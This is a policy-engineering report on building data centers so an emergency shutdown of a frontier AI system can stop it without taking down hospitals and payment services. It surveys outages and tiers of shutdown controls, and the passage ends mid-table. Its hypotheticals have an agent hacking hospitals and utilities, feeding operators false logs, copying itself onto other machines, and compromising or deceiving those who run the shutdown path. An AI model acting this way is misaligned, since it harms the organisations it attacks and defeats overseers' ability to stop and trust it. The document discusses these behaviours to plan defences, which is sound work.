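# Designing Data Centers So That an Emergency AI Shutdown Can Be Proportionate

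## The problem of switching off one AI system in a shared data center

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is a rapid stop, ordered by a government or carried out by a company, of a system that people believe is causing grave harm or is about to. The systems at issue are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the products built on them. They run in data centers, many of which also do a lot of other work. The same site, or the same management software, may also support critical services such as hospital records, payments and emergency calls. A service is critical if interrupting it quickly endangers life, safety or the working of the economy. Anyone who wants to stop the AI within minutes therefore has to consider which other services would stop too.

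Switching off one AI system in a shared data center was mostly a thought experiment until 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a bipartisan group in Congress cited the episode in a bill. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Other proposals followed. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers had left unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. What a switch shuts off depends largely on engineering, starting with the layout of the buildings.

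### From the site down to the chip

A data center is a warehouse-like building full of computers, with the power and cooling they need. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, sort them into four types. A single organization runs an enterprise data center for its own use. The operator of a colocation data center rents space to many customers. The big cloud companies build hyperscale data centers, and AI data centers hold specialized machines for AI. Operators usually state capacity as the most power a site can draw, and data centers in the United Kingdom total about 2 gigawatts (GW), or 2,000 megawatts (MW).

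The largest unit is the site, or campus, which may hold several buildings. Each building contains halls, the halls contain rows of cabinets called racks, and each rack holds servers, which are individual computers with one or more chips. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes Fairwater, a Wisconsin campus with three buildings on 315 acres. Each rack there holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. A rack of this kind uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

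Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, had the most computing equipment of any known AI site in late November 2026, which Epoch AI put at 1,246 MW. That is roughly ten thousand times the power of one rack. A shutdown could in principle stop a single rack, the whole campus, or anything in between. Granularity is how small a part an operator can stop while the rest keeps running. Bystander load is the computing that goes down although nobody meant to stop it, and it can also be measured in megawatts.

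### The cloud on top of the buildings

Most customers of a cloud company are tenants who rent computing by the hour or the year, and software decides which physical machine does their work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its buildings into 39 geographic regions. According to TechChannel's *Understanding Availability Zones*, these regions contain 123 availability zones. Each zone has its own power and networking, so a fire or a failed transformer in one should leave the others running.

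The software that assigns the machines is the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines it as the part of a service that creates, changes and deletes resources, and the data plane as the part that does the service's actual work. Starting a rented server is a control-plane action, but the running server is part of the data plane.

Capital One runs on Amazon's cloud, and its *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* points out that the control plane, the software that starts and stops rented servers, can fail or be shut off without affecting servers already running. Turning off the control plane would therefore leave a dangerous AI running and remove the most precise tool for stopping it. Physically separate zones can also depend on one control plane, as theCUBE Research noted after an AWS failure in October 2025, so two tenants in different buildings with different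 power feeds may still share one.

### Training and inference

Frontier AI developers use these buildings in two different ways. One is training, which produces a model by having the system make predictions about data, check them and adjust itself, trillions of times. Many thousands of chips work on the same job and have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together on one very fast network. An ordinary cloud data center runs many small, unrelated jobs. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) presents the Fairwater design as a departure from the traditional cloud data center, with a single flat network that can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

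Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Requests are mostly independent, so a company can run many copies of the model in many places, and each copy is small. Microsoft says one Fairwater rack produces 865,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. Epoch AI puts the speed of frontier models at about 100 words a second per answer, so one rack could produce several thousand answers at once. Microsoft does not name the model behind its figure, and a larger one would be slower, but the order of magnitude is enough to show that a capable system does not need a whole campus to run.

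*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting power to AI systems, concludes that the sites that could run a given model are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have trained it. For example, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, lists just over 1 GW of active power across 49 data centers in its *1Q26 Results* (2026), or a little over 20 MW each on average. Together, the 49 sites have about as much power as one of the giant campuses.

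In total, though, inference uses a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its computing that year went to research and training and half to inference. OpenAI was therefore probably using close to a gigawatt to answer requests from around a billion users.

### Why inference shares and the biggest clusters mostly do not

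Very large training clusters tend to get their own sites. They need so much power in one place, and such unusual cooling and networking, that building a new site is easier than fitting them in beside ordinary customers. These sites are also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

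This is only a tendency, though. Meta's Prometheus, now among the largest AI sites in the world, began in 2017 as a conventional data center and shifted to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Stand-alone sites can also do more than train models. Anthropic rents capacity at the original Colossus, in Memphis, to serve subscribers to its Claude models, according to Fortune's *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (2026). Epoch AI also cautions that an operator may divide a big site among several users.

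Inference is more mixed, mainly because of who owns the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) finds that cloud partners own virtually all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Those partners also sell the same models to their own customers, and the developer may have no operational control over the computing that serves them. It may therefore be unable to stop every copy of its model. Epoch AI estimates that this resold inference made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total computing in 2025.

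Cloud companies also make more money from machines that can switch between jobs, because expensive chips are then less likely to sit idle. On an earnings call in October 2025, Microsoft described a "fungible fleet" that handles every stage of AI work along with databases, streaming and recommendation engines. A few months earlier, it had said that every region of Azure, its cloud, was "AI-first". The spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, gives companies another reason to combine AI with other computing, because agents need ordinary processors and databases as well as GPUs. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that customers increasingly build on AI and non-AI infrastructure together.

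Routing spreads the work further. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* shows that a customer who chose global routing for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, could have a request answered in any of the commercial AWS regions, where ordinary businesses keep their systems.

There is good evidence that AI systems share regions, owners and control software with other tenants, but the claim that they also share rooms and power feeds is mostly inferred from how the business works. The evidence does not prove that a frontier model and a hospital's records sit in the same hall, because a region contains many buildings and outsiders seldom know which tenant is where. Epoch AI says that even for finished AI data centers, it often cannot be sure who is using the machines.

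For most uses, an AI model doesn't have to be near its users, so physics doesn't force it to share a data center. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, by Epoch AI's calculation, while a frontier model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Self-driving cars and some games are exceptions. Companies run chatbots and coding agents in shared data centers for commercial reasons, and could stop sharing if they were willing to bear the cost.

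### Three questions about proportionality

Suppose now that somebody does have to stop a system, and that stopping it will hurt people who have nothing to do with it. Whether the action is proportionate depends on three questions:

1. Does the measure work?
2. Is there a less harmful measure that also works?
3. Is the harm excessive for the danger averted?

Lawyers call these suitability, necessity and proportionality in the strict sense. A measure has to pass all three. Cutting a building's grid connection fails on suitability if its generators then start up, however grave the danger. Shutting down a whole region to stop one rented server fails on necessity if the operator could have deleted the server.

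*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise et al., 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. It advises officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt the incident, and then to find out who controls it and how to check that it worked. It adds that an agent that has escaped its operator may call for several broad measures at once, and that a more extensive incident may justify more disruption.

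The measures available to compare under the second question depend a good deal on how the data center is built. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and hides this from the firm by feeding it false logs. The developer of the original model has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

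Suppose a hypothetical data center draws 30 MW. The agent's servers fill one hall and draw 2 MW, and the tenants in the other halls include a hospital group's records system and a payments processor. If the only working switch cuts off the whole building, officials have no less harmful way to stop the agent. They have to weigh its break-ins against cutting off 28 MW of other tenants' servers, some of which help keep patients safe, and they may well decide to wait. If each hall instead has its own power and network cutoffs, and the operator has tested them, officials can stop the agent without cutting off any other tenant. Shutting down the whole building would then be disproportionate, however dangerous the agent was, because a less harmful measure would have stopped it.

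The two versions involve the same agent and the same law, and differ only in the equipment an electrical engineer installed, perhaps years earlier. This is somewhat perverse, because an operator who installs only a main switch makes using it "necessary". The necessity test depends on the options available on the day, regardless of why there were so few.

The law of war has a similar problem. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face once fighting starts.

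The hall switch also has to stop the agent. If the agent has already copied itself onto other tenants' machines, cutting off its hall leaves the copies running, and the larger shutdown becomes an option again.

### Separation and granularity

One way to improve the choices in that building before anything goes wrong is to keep frontier AI physically separate from the hosting of critical services, in a different room, building or site. Had the agent's firm leased space in a building with no hospital or payments tenants, using even a crude main switch would have been much easier to justify. Logical separation, which divides tenants on the same site by software, network and access rules, is cheaper but leaves them sharing power and often a control plane.

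The other remedy is to leave the tenants where they are and build granular controls that can stop one hall, one rack or one customer's machines while everything else keeps running. This suits the mixed sites where much inference happens, but it depends on the controls working under pressure, possibly against a system that is trying to defeat them. Separating AI from other tenants relies less on such controls, but it gives up some of the flexibility that led cloud companies to mix their customers. An operator can do both, for instance by giving frontier AI its own building and dividing that building into halls that switch off independently. Even a building used only for AI can have customers who are not involved in the emergency. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing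 at the end of 2025.

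## What stops working when a shared data center goes offline

The closest evidence of what a blunt shutdown would do comes from data centers that went offline for other reasons. Three recent cases are well documented: a fire at a South Korean government data center in September 2025, a software fault in Amazon's Virginia cloud region the next month, and drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026. In all three, services failed even though their own machines were undamaged.

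### A fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) hosts government computer systems at a center in Daejeon. On September 26, 2025, workers there were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement when one sparked and started a fire. They were moving the batteries to keep them away from the servers, according to *Directions for AI Government Infrastructure Governance and Innovation* by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026). The fire burned out one server room, but all 709 government systems at the center stopped.

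Firefighters needed nearly 22 hours to put out a fire at a South Korean government data center, according to The Korea Times (2025). The first official count had 647 systems offline, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal government networks. The outage took down the national grievance portal and a platform that civil servants use for their work, and it stopped automated reporting of infectious diseases nationwide.

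Of the 647 systems in the first count, the fire destroyed 96, and officials shut down the other 551, about 85 percent, as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). Officials cut the power to undamaged rooms at once to keep the damage from spreading, and they skipped the standard shutdown procedure. That slowed the restart, the government explained in The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored*.

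The staff had to restart equipment in order. By the morning of September 28, they had more than half of the network equipment and 763 of 767 core security devices running again and could begin checking the 551 undamaged systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. On October 17, three weeks after the fire, only 357 of the 709 systems were back, according to the same newspaper's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*. At least 194 of the undamaged systems, which officials had turned off as a precaution, were therefore still down. Some of them may have depended on equipment in the burnt room.

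The government restored the important systems first. After three weeks, it had recovered 31 of the 40 systems in its top grade and about 40 percent of those in the lowest, but nine top-grade systems were still offline.

Officials also underestimated how long the repair would take. They first said that rebuilding the 96 destroyed systems at another center, in Daegu, would take at least two weeks, then said up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). The last systems came back on December 30, after 95 days.

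If most of the 709 systems had had a working copy in another city, the outage would have lasted hours. The best-documented fallback was manual. The electronic arrival card for foreign visitors relied on address data in Daejeon, so travelers could no longer enter where they were staying. Immigration officers checked and entered the addresses at the counter until the data came back on September 29, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). Manual processing would be much harder for a tax system or a payments network.

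### A software fault in Virginia

In the second case, a database called DynamoDB became unreachable in Amazon's Northern Virginia region on the night of October 19, 2025, although no building was damaged. Many of Amazon's other cloud services use that database, so they began to fail too.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the cause to DNS, the internet's address book. One program writes plans that list the machines to which the database's address should point. A second program applies the plans, and AWS runs three independent copies of it in different availability zones to protect against the loss of a zone. That night, one copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the plan that had just been applied. This left the database with no address, and the software could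 not repair the error by itself. Spreading the copies across zones did not prevent the fault because it came from the way they interacted.

Servers that customers had already started kept running normally throughout, but customers had trouble starting new ones, and this problem lasted far longer than the original fault.

| What failed in Virginia | Began (Pacific time) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
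| Connections to the database | 11:48 p.m., October 19 | 2:40 a.m., October 20 |
| Starting new servers | 11:48 p.m., October 19 | 1:50 p.m., October 20 |
| Call-center service, with a partial recovery in between | 11:56 p.m., October 19 | 1:20 p.m., October 20 |
| Some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers | 5:30 a.m., October 20 | 2:09 p.m., October 20 |
| Last of the data-warehouse clusters | 11:47 p.m., October 19 | 4:05 a.m., October 21 |

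Engineers fixed the address records in a little over two and a half hours, but the control plane then failed in a new way. It holds a short lease on every physical server, which it must regularly renew using the database. Many leases had lapsed during the outage. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that they timed out again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers held back new requests and restarted parts of the system until the leases recovered. By then a backlog of network changes had built up. New servers came online without working connections, and some healthy equipment failed automatic health checks, so the software took it out of service.

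Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although changes were slow to pass between those copies and Virginia. Other customers had trouble despite having nothing in Virginia. Some could not sign in to the management console for other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one type of login could not query Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, because a defect made it look up user groups in Virginia. AWS's support center moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a separate account system gave it wrong information.

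The outage may also have affected systems as far away as Bahrain. The country's e-government authority, iGA (2025), announced on October 23 that a global cloud disruption had affected a few government systems, though it did not name the cloud company.

These distant failures matter for emergency planning because a list of a building's tenants would not reveal them. In May 2026, overheating and a power problem hit one of the Virginia zones. ScyllaDB (2026), a database company with customers there, reported no data loss or effect on customers. For that company, losing machines in one zone was a smaller problem than the missing address record had been for much of the region.

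The other fault was in Tokyo in November 2026. Customers there had trouble starting servers for almost six hours, though existing servers kept running, according to *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), an entry in AWS's public outage log. For some of that time, AWS also lost its data on whether servers were healthy and told customers to rely on their own measurements. An official who ordered a shutdown during such a fault would have trouble confirming what had stopped.

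### Drone strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, drones hit an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. AWS later confirmed the drone strike, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The fire department turned off the building's power and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn them back on. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an ordered shutdown, because a public authority switched off a whole building for safety reasons.

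At first the region kept working well. It had three availability zones, and AWS reported that customers who had spread their applications across them were unaffected. Amazon's main storage service, which AWS had designed to survive the loss of one zone, worked normally. But some requests to change network settings failed even in the healthy zones, and new servers took longer to start because so many customers wanted them.

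About 17 hours later a second zone lost power. Storage and database requests began failing at high rates, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region, and the management console stopped working properly. Servers already running in the third zone kept running, but some services there were impaired because they depended on the other two zones.

Banking apps failed across the UAE on March 2. *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (Khan, 2026) reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact center were down for 48 hours, while its branches, cash machines and web banking kept working. Two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, also had outages, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. The timing fits the loss of the second zone that morning, but Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank did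 not say what caused its outage. In a March 5 statement, *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable, and Well-Positioned* (CBUAE, 2026), the governor of the central bank said that banks were serving customers without disruption.

The central bank also gave lenders "temporary relief" to host some data abroad, according to The National's *Banks can't afford to fall behind on AI* (2026). This suggests that rules about keeping data in the country had limited where banks could store copies. A bank under such rules may have three copies of its records and still lose access to all of them when one region fails.

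Neighboring Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, after which the whole region was unavailable. An AWS fact sheet (2026) reports that Bahrain has moved over 85 percent of its government workloads to the cloud, but does not give the share hosted in that region. In September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice from a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud, told customers with copies in several regions to expect little or no impact.

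### Knowing what a site hosts

After the fire in Daejeon, officials did not know exactly which systems had stopped. They first reported 647, then corrected the figure to 709 on October 9, almost two weeks after the fire. They made the correction once NIRS had restored its own management system, which apparently held the best inventory. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire* gives the new total.

South Korea had already seen the need for better records before this happened. After its administrative network failed in 2023, it amended its e-government law in January 2025. The interior ministry's draft decree under that law, *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Electronic Government Act*, covers outage plans, the grading of systems by importance, and regular surveys of those systems.

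Anyone ordering an emergency shutdown would need to have such a register beforehand and be able to read it with the site off. Besides the site's tenants, it should list the services elsewhere that depend on the site's software, as the Virginia case shows. It should also give the location of each critical service's copies, since two copies in one region can fail together, as the Gulf case shows. It should record how long each service takes to restart, ideally as measured in a drill. The register would also be very useful to an attacker, so operators would have to guard it closely.

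A data center's size is a poor guide to which essential services depend on it. The United Kingdom has treated data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, as Clark and colleagues note, and the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), now before the UK Parliament, would regulate those above certain megawatt thresholds. A small site that handles ambulance calls could fall below the threshold. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment that would let the regulator include a data center of any size based on its customers and its connections to essential services.

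### How an ordered shutdown would differ

A shutdown order should do less damage than these cases in some respects. It would not burn servers or destroy data, so the 95 days in Daejeon and the permanent losses in the Gulf are too pessimistic as estimates. With a fire next door, Daejeon's officials did not shut systems down properly in a planned sequence or keep the network, security and management equipment running. Operators responding to an order could do both, which would let them restart the rest sooner.

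Operators could warn tenants too, but how useful a warning is depends on how much time it gives them. In Bahrain, AWS told customers to leave after the first zone failed. They had weeks to move, and most had done so by the time the second zone failed in April. With ten minutes' notice, a hospital could switch to a copy of its systems already running elsewhere or get out its paper forms, but it could not move its records to another country.

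An ordered shutdown could be worse in other respects. Tenants in the Gulf could move to Amazon's regions in Europe, Asia or the United States because those were working normally. If a dangerous AI system were running in many regions and officials shut down all of them, tenants' backup copies would stop along with the originals. AWS had to wait for the fire department before restarting. After an ordered shutdown, the restart might have to wait for someone to decide that the AI was really gone, which could take longer than a fire safety check.

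Any judgment about whether a shutdown is proportionate should include the time needed to restart. Officials might plan to keep a building off for one hour while they remove an AI system from it, but the disruption could last much longer. In Virginia, a fault that engineers fixed in under three hours disrupted some customers for more than a day, and in Daejeon many systems that had only been switched off were still down three weeks later.

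## Controls that stop part of a data center

An operator rarely has to turn off a whole building to stop one AI system running in it. Operators can intervene at ten or more points between a customer's password and the main power feed, and intervening at each point affects a different set of people.

In the Georgetown guide to kill switches, Feldgoise and colleagues sort these controls into levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act online. At each level, at least one party can technically carry out the order, and that party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level also has precise and blunt options. At the network level, an operator can block one address or cut the connections among many. At the infrastructure level, the order can cover anything from one chip to a whole data center. The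 number of bystanders affected therefore depends on the option chosen as well as the level.

### From one account to the whole site

The table below lists the controls roughly from narrowest to broadest. A model endpoint is the network address where a model receives requests. A job is a piece of work that scheduling software has assigned to particular machines. A virtual machine is a rented computer that exists only in software, so several can share one server. A cluster is a group of servers joined by a fast network. The times are rough estimates for an operator who has rehearsed the action and already knows the target.

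| Control | Who holds it | What it stops | Time | Losses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or key | Developer, cloud company or tenant | One customer's access | Seconds to minutes | Unfinished requests | The agent has other credentials |
| Model endpoint | Developer, or the cloud company serving the model | Everyone's use of the model at that address | Minutes | Unfinished requests | Copies run at other addresses |
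| Job | Tenant or cluster operator | One training run or task | Seconds to minutes | Work since the last save | Software restarts the job |
| Virtual machine | Tenant or cloud company | One rented computer | Minutes | Contents of its memory | Software starts a replacement |
| Server | Cloud company or data center operator | Every virtual machine on it | Minutes | Memory, for all its tenants | Records point to the wrong server |
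| Rack | Data center operator | Every server in the cabinet | Minutes | Memory, for all its tenants | Another rack holds a copy |
| Cluster | Cluster operator | Every job on the linked servers | Minutes | Each job's work since its last save | A copy runs outside the cluster |
| Network segment | Network operator | Communication, while computing continues | Seconds to minutes | Open connections | Someone overlooks a connection |
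| Hall | Data center operator | Every tenant in the room | Minutes | Memory, for the whole room | Backup power takes over |
| Site | Data center operator or power company | Everything | Minutes to hours | Memory, for the whole site | Generators start, or copies run elsewhere |

The controls near the top are quick because an operator only has to type a command, but other software often undoes them. Cloud customers commonly set the control plane to keep a certain number of virtual machines running. If an operator deletes one, the control plane starts another, so the operator has to change that setting too. Similarly, closing an account doesn't always cancel the temporary credentials it has already issued, and some of those stay valid for hours.

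Turning off a server erases its memory, which may hold the only record of what an agent was doing. Closing its network connections leaves the memory intact for investigators, and the operator can reverse it within minutes. The AI keeps computing but can't reach anything. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization, considers a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable," he says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

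A training run usually halts when it loses some of its servers, but inference copies on the remaining servers keep running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the minimum for running one copy of some of the best models of 2024 at around ten chips. An operator who turns off 49 of a system's 50 racks may stop a training run completely, or may leave an agent working at a fiftieth of its former scale.

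The table orders the controls by how much hardware they stop, which doesn't always match how much harm they cause. Stopping a rack might affect one customer, while stopping a popular endpoint might affect millions of people, some of them in hospitals.

Colgan and colleagues at Brown University arrange the options as a ladder of six rungs. For each, they name who would act and why it might not work:

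1. The developer, or the firm using the model, detects the problem by monitoring. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching carefully.
2. The developer or cloud company voluntarily disconnects the system or revokes its credentials. The agent may have accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on machines it doesn't control.
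4. The data center operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Authorities compel internet carriers and exchanges to disconnect the site. They have to reach many private companies, and one missed path is a problem.
6. The power company disconnects the site from the grid. Backup power may keep it running, or the agent may use computers abroad.

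These failures can have a common cause. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system might deceive or pressure the people on several rungs at once. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that the six rungs would fail independently.

The ladder goes straight from the model on rung 3 to the whole facility on rung 4. That may well describe many sites today, but it means that an official whose request to the developer has failed would next be asking to stop every tenant in the building. Controls for individual jobs, servers, racks and halls fit between those two rungs.

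### Logical separation

Those intermediate controls help only if the operator has divided the site to match them. If a clinic's virtual machine and the dangerous agent share a server, turning off the server stops both. Logical separation prevents this without moving either one to another building.

The simplest step is to run frontier AI on dedicated machines, so that the operator can turn off a server or rack without stopping another tenant's work. The operator can then put those machines in their own network segment, with a few known connections to everything else. Closing those connections isolates the AI and leaves the other tenants online. A service can also run as independent cells, each a complete copy that serves some of the customers and shares as little as possible with the other cells. Stopping one cell affects only its own customers.

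A separate control plane for the AI machines lets the operator freeze or disable it without losing the ability to manage the hospital's servers. It also keeps an agent that gains administrator rights over the AI machines from automatically gaining them over everything else on the site. But as the Virginia outage showed, services that look separate can share a database or an address system, so an operator has to look for hidden connections and test what happens when one side stops.

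Network separation can also be partial. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a physical switch, intended for checking compliance with a treaty, that sets the link between groups of chips to either full speed or about 1 megabit a second. The slow setting can carry text but is far too slow for training a large model across the groups. Moving the full file of Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, over such a link would take about 75 days, though heavy compression might reduce that to about five. In an emergency, the slow setting could make it hard for a model to copy itself out while officials decide what to do. The slow setting wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into other companies, since the commands it sends are only text.

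The last requirement is an accurate record of what runs where. Cloud companies' billing and usage records already contain the basic data, including the chips allocated, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as deployable now for monitoring. Software that schedules AI jobs holds more information. The system in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) tracks active jobs, the resources they use and their priorities in real time, and can slow chips or pause less important jobs when the grid is short of power.

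A 2025 field test suggests that such control works in a commercial cloud. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that in a simulated grid emergency, a cluster of 256 GPUs in Oracle's Phoenix region cut its power by 15 percent and then by a further 10 percent, while its jobs stayed within their agreed performance limits. However, none of the jobs resisted the controls, and nobody tried to stop one completely.

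Records are less reliable when someone wants to mislead the operator. For example, a tenant can describe an AI agent as a billing application. Ansari cites classifiers that identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power and network use, but researchers haven't systematically tested them on deliberately disguised workloads. The classifiers also don't identify which model a rack is running or for whom, which an official would need to know in an emergency.

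### Switches inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the switch into the chip itself. In this design, each AI chip contains thousands of small circuits, and each circuit controls something the chip needs to calculate. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority, which signs a license that is valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to an allowance that falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks its part of the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

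This is a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless someone keeps approving it. Petrie chose it because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are hidden, shielded and offline. It works well against theft and smuggling but is less clearly suited to an emergency in a known building, because how soon the chips stop depends on how long each license lasts.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't stop legitimate users. An official who refused to renew one might then have to wait days for the chip to stop. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes to Hall that a chip should need an approval message every minute to keep running. That would be fast enough, but a fault of a few minutes in the approval service would stop every chip that depended on it. Amazon had a milder version of this problem when its server leases lapsed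 in Virginia.

The keys that sign the licenses are another weak point. A thief could use them to approve any use, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

Chip licenses are still at the research stage. Ansari rates suspending a cloud account as deployable now, but classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible and lacking working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. If development started at the end of 2026, the switches would therefore be in wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

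Older chips would remain a gap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that manufacturers can't add such licenses to existing chips unless the chips already have suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a somewhat more optimistic assessment of updating current chips, which it estimates would take one to three years, but it describes the result as very unlikely to withstand a government determined to break it.

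A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that turning off a whole chip also stops harmless work on it. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and restricted its internal memory in several ways. Reducing one resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80 percent, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a thousandth of a second. Different restrictions affected different stages of a model's work, so an operator would probably have to combine them. Because a throttled model is still running, throttling is most useful while officials are unsure whether there is an emergency.

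Compulsory off switches in chips have little political support. Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The bill is about tracking exported chips. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in June, states that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch, and it excludes chips in the United States. The objection is about security as well as commerce, since a remote off switch in every chip would be an attractive target for an enemy.

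At a site whose location is known, operators can already turn off a server or a rack without waiting for new chips, provided the order gets through.

### A shutdown path the AI cannot reach

A shutdown order might not get through if it travels over systems that the AI can change. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent could compromise the computers that would carry out a shutdown, or send its operators false monitoring data so that nobody orders one. The risk is greater where companies use AI agents to run their infrastructure. An agent that repairs servers needs permission to start and stop them, which would also let it restart a server that someone had just shut down. Ma and Forzani describe this as a dilemma of access, because an agent is only useful with broad privileges that it could also misuse.

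Refineries and chemical plants have long had similar controls, which halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Engineers normally keep these safety systems separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day, so that one fault doesn't disable both.

Many data center servers contain a small management computer that can cut the main machine's power even when its operating system has failed. An operator could connect these management computers to a network that neither the tenants nor the ordinary control plane can reach, and give the credentials to a few people but not to any AI tools. Racks and halls could have physical switches as a backup.

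The signal that triggers a power switch needs as much protection as the switch itself, because a well-guarded switch is little use if it is operated from a dashboard that the AI has taken over. Ma and Forzani require the signal that starts their throttling either to come from within the same protected domain as the throttling hardware or to carry a cryptographic signature that the hardware can check.

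Operators also need to confirm the result without relying on the target's own reports. A power meter on the rack can show that consumption has fallen, and a camera or a technician can confirm that a cable is disconnected. Independent confirmation can matter even without an adversary, as the Tokyo fault showed.

An independent shutdown path creates a new way to attack the site. A criminal who gained control of it could turn off a hospital's servers. Requiring two people to approve each use would reduce this risk but make shutdown somewhat slower. Connecting the path only to the racks that run frontier AI would also help, and this is much easier when those racks run nothing else.

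### What a smaller cut saves

A hypothetical site draws 100 MW across four halls of 25 MW each. The target uses 5 MW in one hall, which also holds 10 MW of other AI work and 10 MW of general hosting, including a hospital group's records. Such a mixture is realistic, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that AI chips often share data centers with other chips. At 100 kW a rack, the target fills about 50 racks. The smallest group of racks that the operator can turn off together and that includes the whole target draws 6 MW.

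The table compares three cuts, first in the original layout and then after the general hosting has moved to another site and its old space is empty.

| Layout | What the operator cuts | Total load | Bystander load | Bystander share | General hosting lost from this hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed hall | Site | 100 MW | 95 MW | 95% | 10 MW |
| Mixed hall | Hall | 25 MW | 20 MW | 80% | 10 MW |
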